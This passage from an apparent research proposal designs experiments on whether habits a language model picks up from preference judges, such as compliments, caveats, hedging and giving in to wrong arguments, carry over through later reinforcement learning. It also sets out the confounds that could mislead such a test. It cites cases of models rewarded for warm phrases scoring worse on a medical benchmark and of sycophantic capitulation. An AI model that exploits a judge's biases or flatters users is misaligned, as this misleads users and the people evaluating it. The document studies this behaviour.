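Another follow-up changes the judge in the middle of a run. Half the runs get 300 steps with judge A and then 300 with judge B, and the other half get the judges in the opposite order. If the experimenter saved the model and optimiser state at step 300 of the main runs, only the second halves need new training. That means 20 half-runs for the controls and the models tuned on A's labels.

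The simplified equations predict that the order of the judges won't matter once a model has spent equal time with both, because their effects add. If compliments are more common when judge A comes last, training has changed something besides their rate. A likely cause is that judge B made compliments so rare, or judge A made them so nearly universal, that few groups still contained answers both with and without compliments, which left the later judge little to compare. The model might also have changed how it writes compliments, which the tester can check by having both judges score edited pairs from before and after the switch.

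In the first steps after the switch, a fixed habit should decline at about the speed that the new judge's premium implies. A much faster drop would suggest that the model could already adjust to different graders, and the belief-training method could then test that directly.

### How the experiment could mislead

Some tests can miss a change because scores start near the top. On Yang and colleagues' stated-opinions test, SmolLM3 scored 91.8 per cent after SFT, 91.8 after preference tuning and 91.7 in its final version. Its rate of giving in to arguments for wrong answers fell by 10.8 points over the same period, so the flat score doesn't mean that training left the model unchanged. Log-odds can make a difference look large when it depends on only a handful of answers. In one of Lu and colleagues' checks, two models refused 99.7 and 99.9 per cent of about 520 harmful requests. That is a difference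 of 1.1 in log-odds, but the first model complied with an average of one or two requests and the second with fewer than one. Using prompts on which the SFT model shows the habit 10 to 90 per cent of the time avoids most of these problems.

If the reference judge shares a training judge's bias, its scores rise or hold steady while independent measures fall. Besides the self-praise run, CHERRL contains a second result that may be an example. The medical model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for warm closing phrases scored 43.2 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for the one trained without a bonus, but the two scored nearly the same on Arena-Hard (10.7 and 10.6). Testing the reference judge on the same edited pairs as the training judges would reveal a shared bias before training. During the experiment, the hidden checker and a small sample of human ratings would also help detect one.

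A model that becomes more accurate can seem to lose a habit it still has. Suppose a model hedges on 10 per cent of the answers it gets right and 40 per cent of those it gets wrong, and RL changes neither rate but raises accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. Overall hedging falls from 25 to 16 per cent, or by 0.56 in log-odds. The contrast cancels this out if the control improves equally, but not if the tuned model learns the task better. A difference in accuracy between the groups is a sign of this problem, and for hedging the tester can correct it by analysing right and wrong answers separately. For capitulation, the tester can restrict the test to questions that every model answers correctly, as Blank and colleagues did, though these will mostly be easy ones.

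Cutting answers short removes the end, where a model often puts its caveats and warm wishes. Lu and colleagues let their models write only 64 tokens in most refusal tests. That was enough to detect a refusal, which comes at the start, but a test for caveats would miss most of them. In RL with a verifier, a low token limit also favours short answers. Reporting the share of answers that reach the limit in each cell shows whether either problem occurred. If one group reaches it more often than another, the comparison of their lengths is unreliable.

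The two judges' labels may also differ in strength. If judge A chooses more consistently than judge B, the same number of DPO steps will move A's models further than B's. Suppose A's labels produce a gap of 1.6 in compliments and B's a gap of 0.5 in caveats, and later RL halves both. The experiment would probably detect the fall of 0.8 and miss the fall of 0.25, so B's habit would seem to have lasted better. Comparing the starting models would reveal the difference in strength before RL begins. Lu and colleagues checked their own DPO stage and found that two models had nearly identical weight changes and chose the preferred answer in new pairs about equally often. If A's and B's models differ on these checks, the experimenter can save several DPO checkpoints and start RL from those that have moved about equally far from the SFT model.

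### A cheaper version from public checkpoints

The option that needs the least compute is to test public checkpoints without training anything. Such testing can be thorough. Yao and colleagues gave all 13 checkpoints a bank of 81 scored prompts for each of 1,140 general-knowledge questions. But testing the SFT, DPO and final versions of a model supplies only $L_{S0}$, $L_{A0}$ and $L_{Aj}$, with the SFT checkpoint used in place of the shuffled one. The control after later RL is missing and a sibling model can't replace it, so carryover can't be calculated.

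For somewhat more money, a tester can create the missing control by running the same RL from Olmo 3's public SFT and DPO checkpoints. This takes 20 runs (two starting models, two later rewards and five seeds), and the tester doesn't have to pay for preference tuning. The obvious habit to measure is giving in to objections that come without an argument, because DPO opened a gap of 1.17 in log-odds between the two checkpoints on that habit. Since the starting models are fixed, only the RL runs vary, and the standard error falls to about 0.16 under the same assumed spread.

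That smaller error applies only to these two checkpoints. Olmo 3 has one public DPO checkpoint of this kind, so we can't tell how much another run of the same preference tuning would have differed. The control also skipped preference tuning, so any effect of extra training counts as carryover. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs were never read by a judge, so the experiment could show that something from preference tuning survived later RL, but not that it came from a judge.
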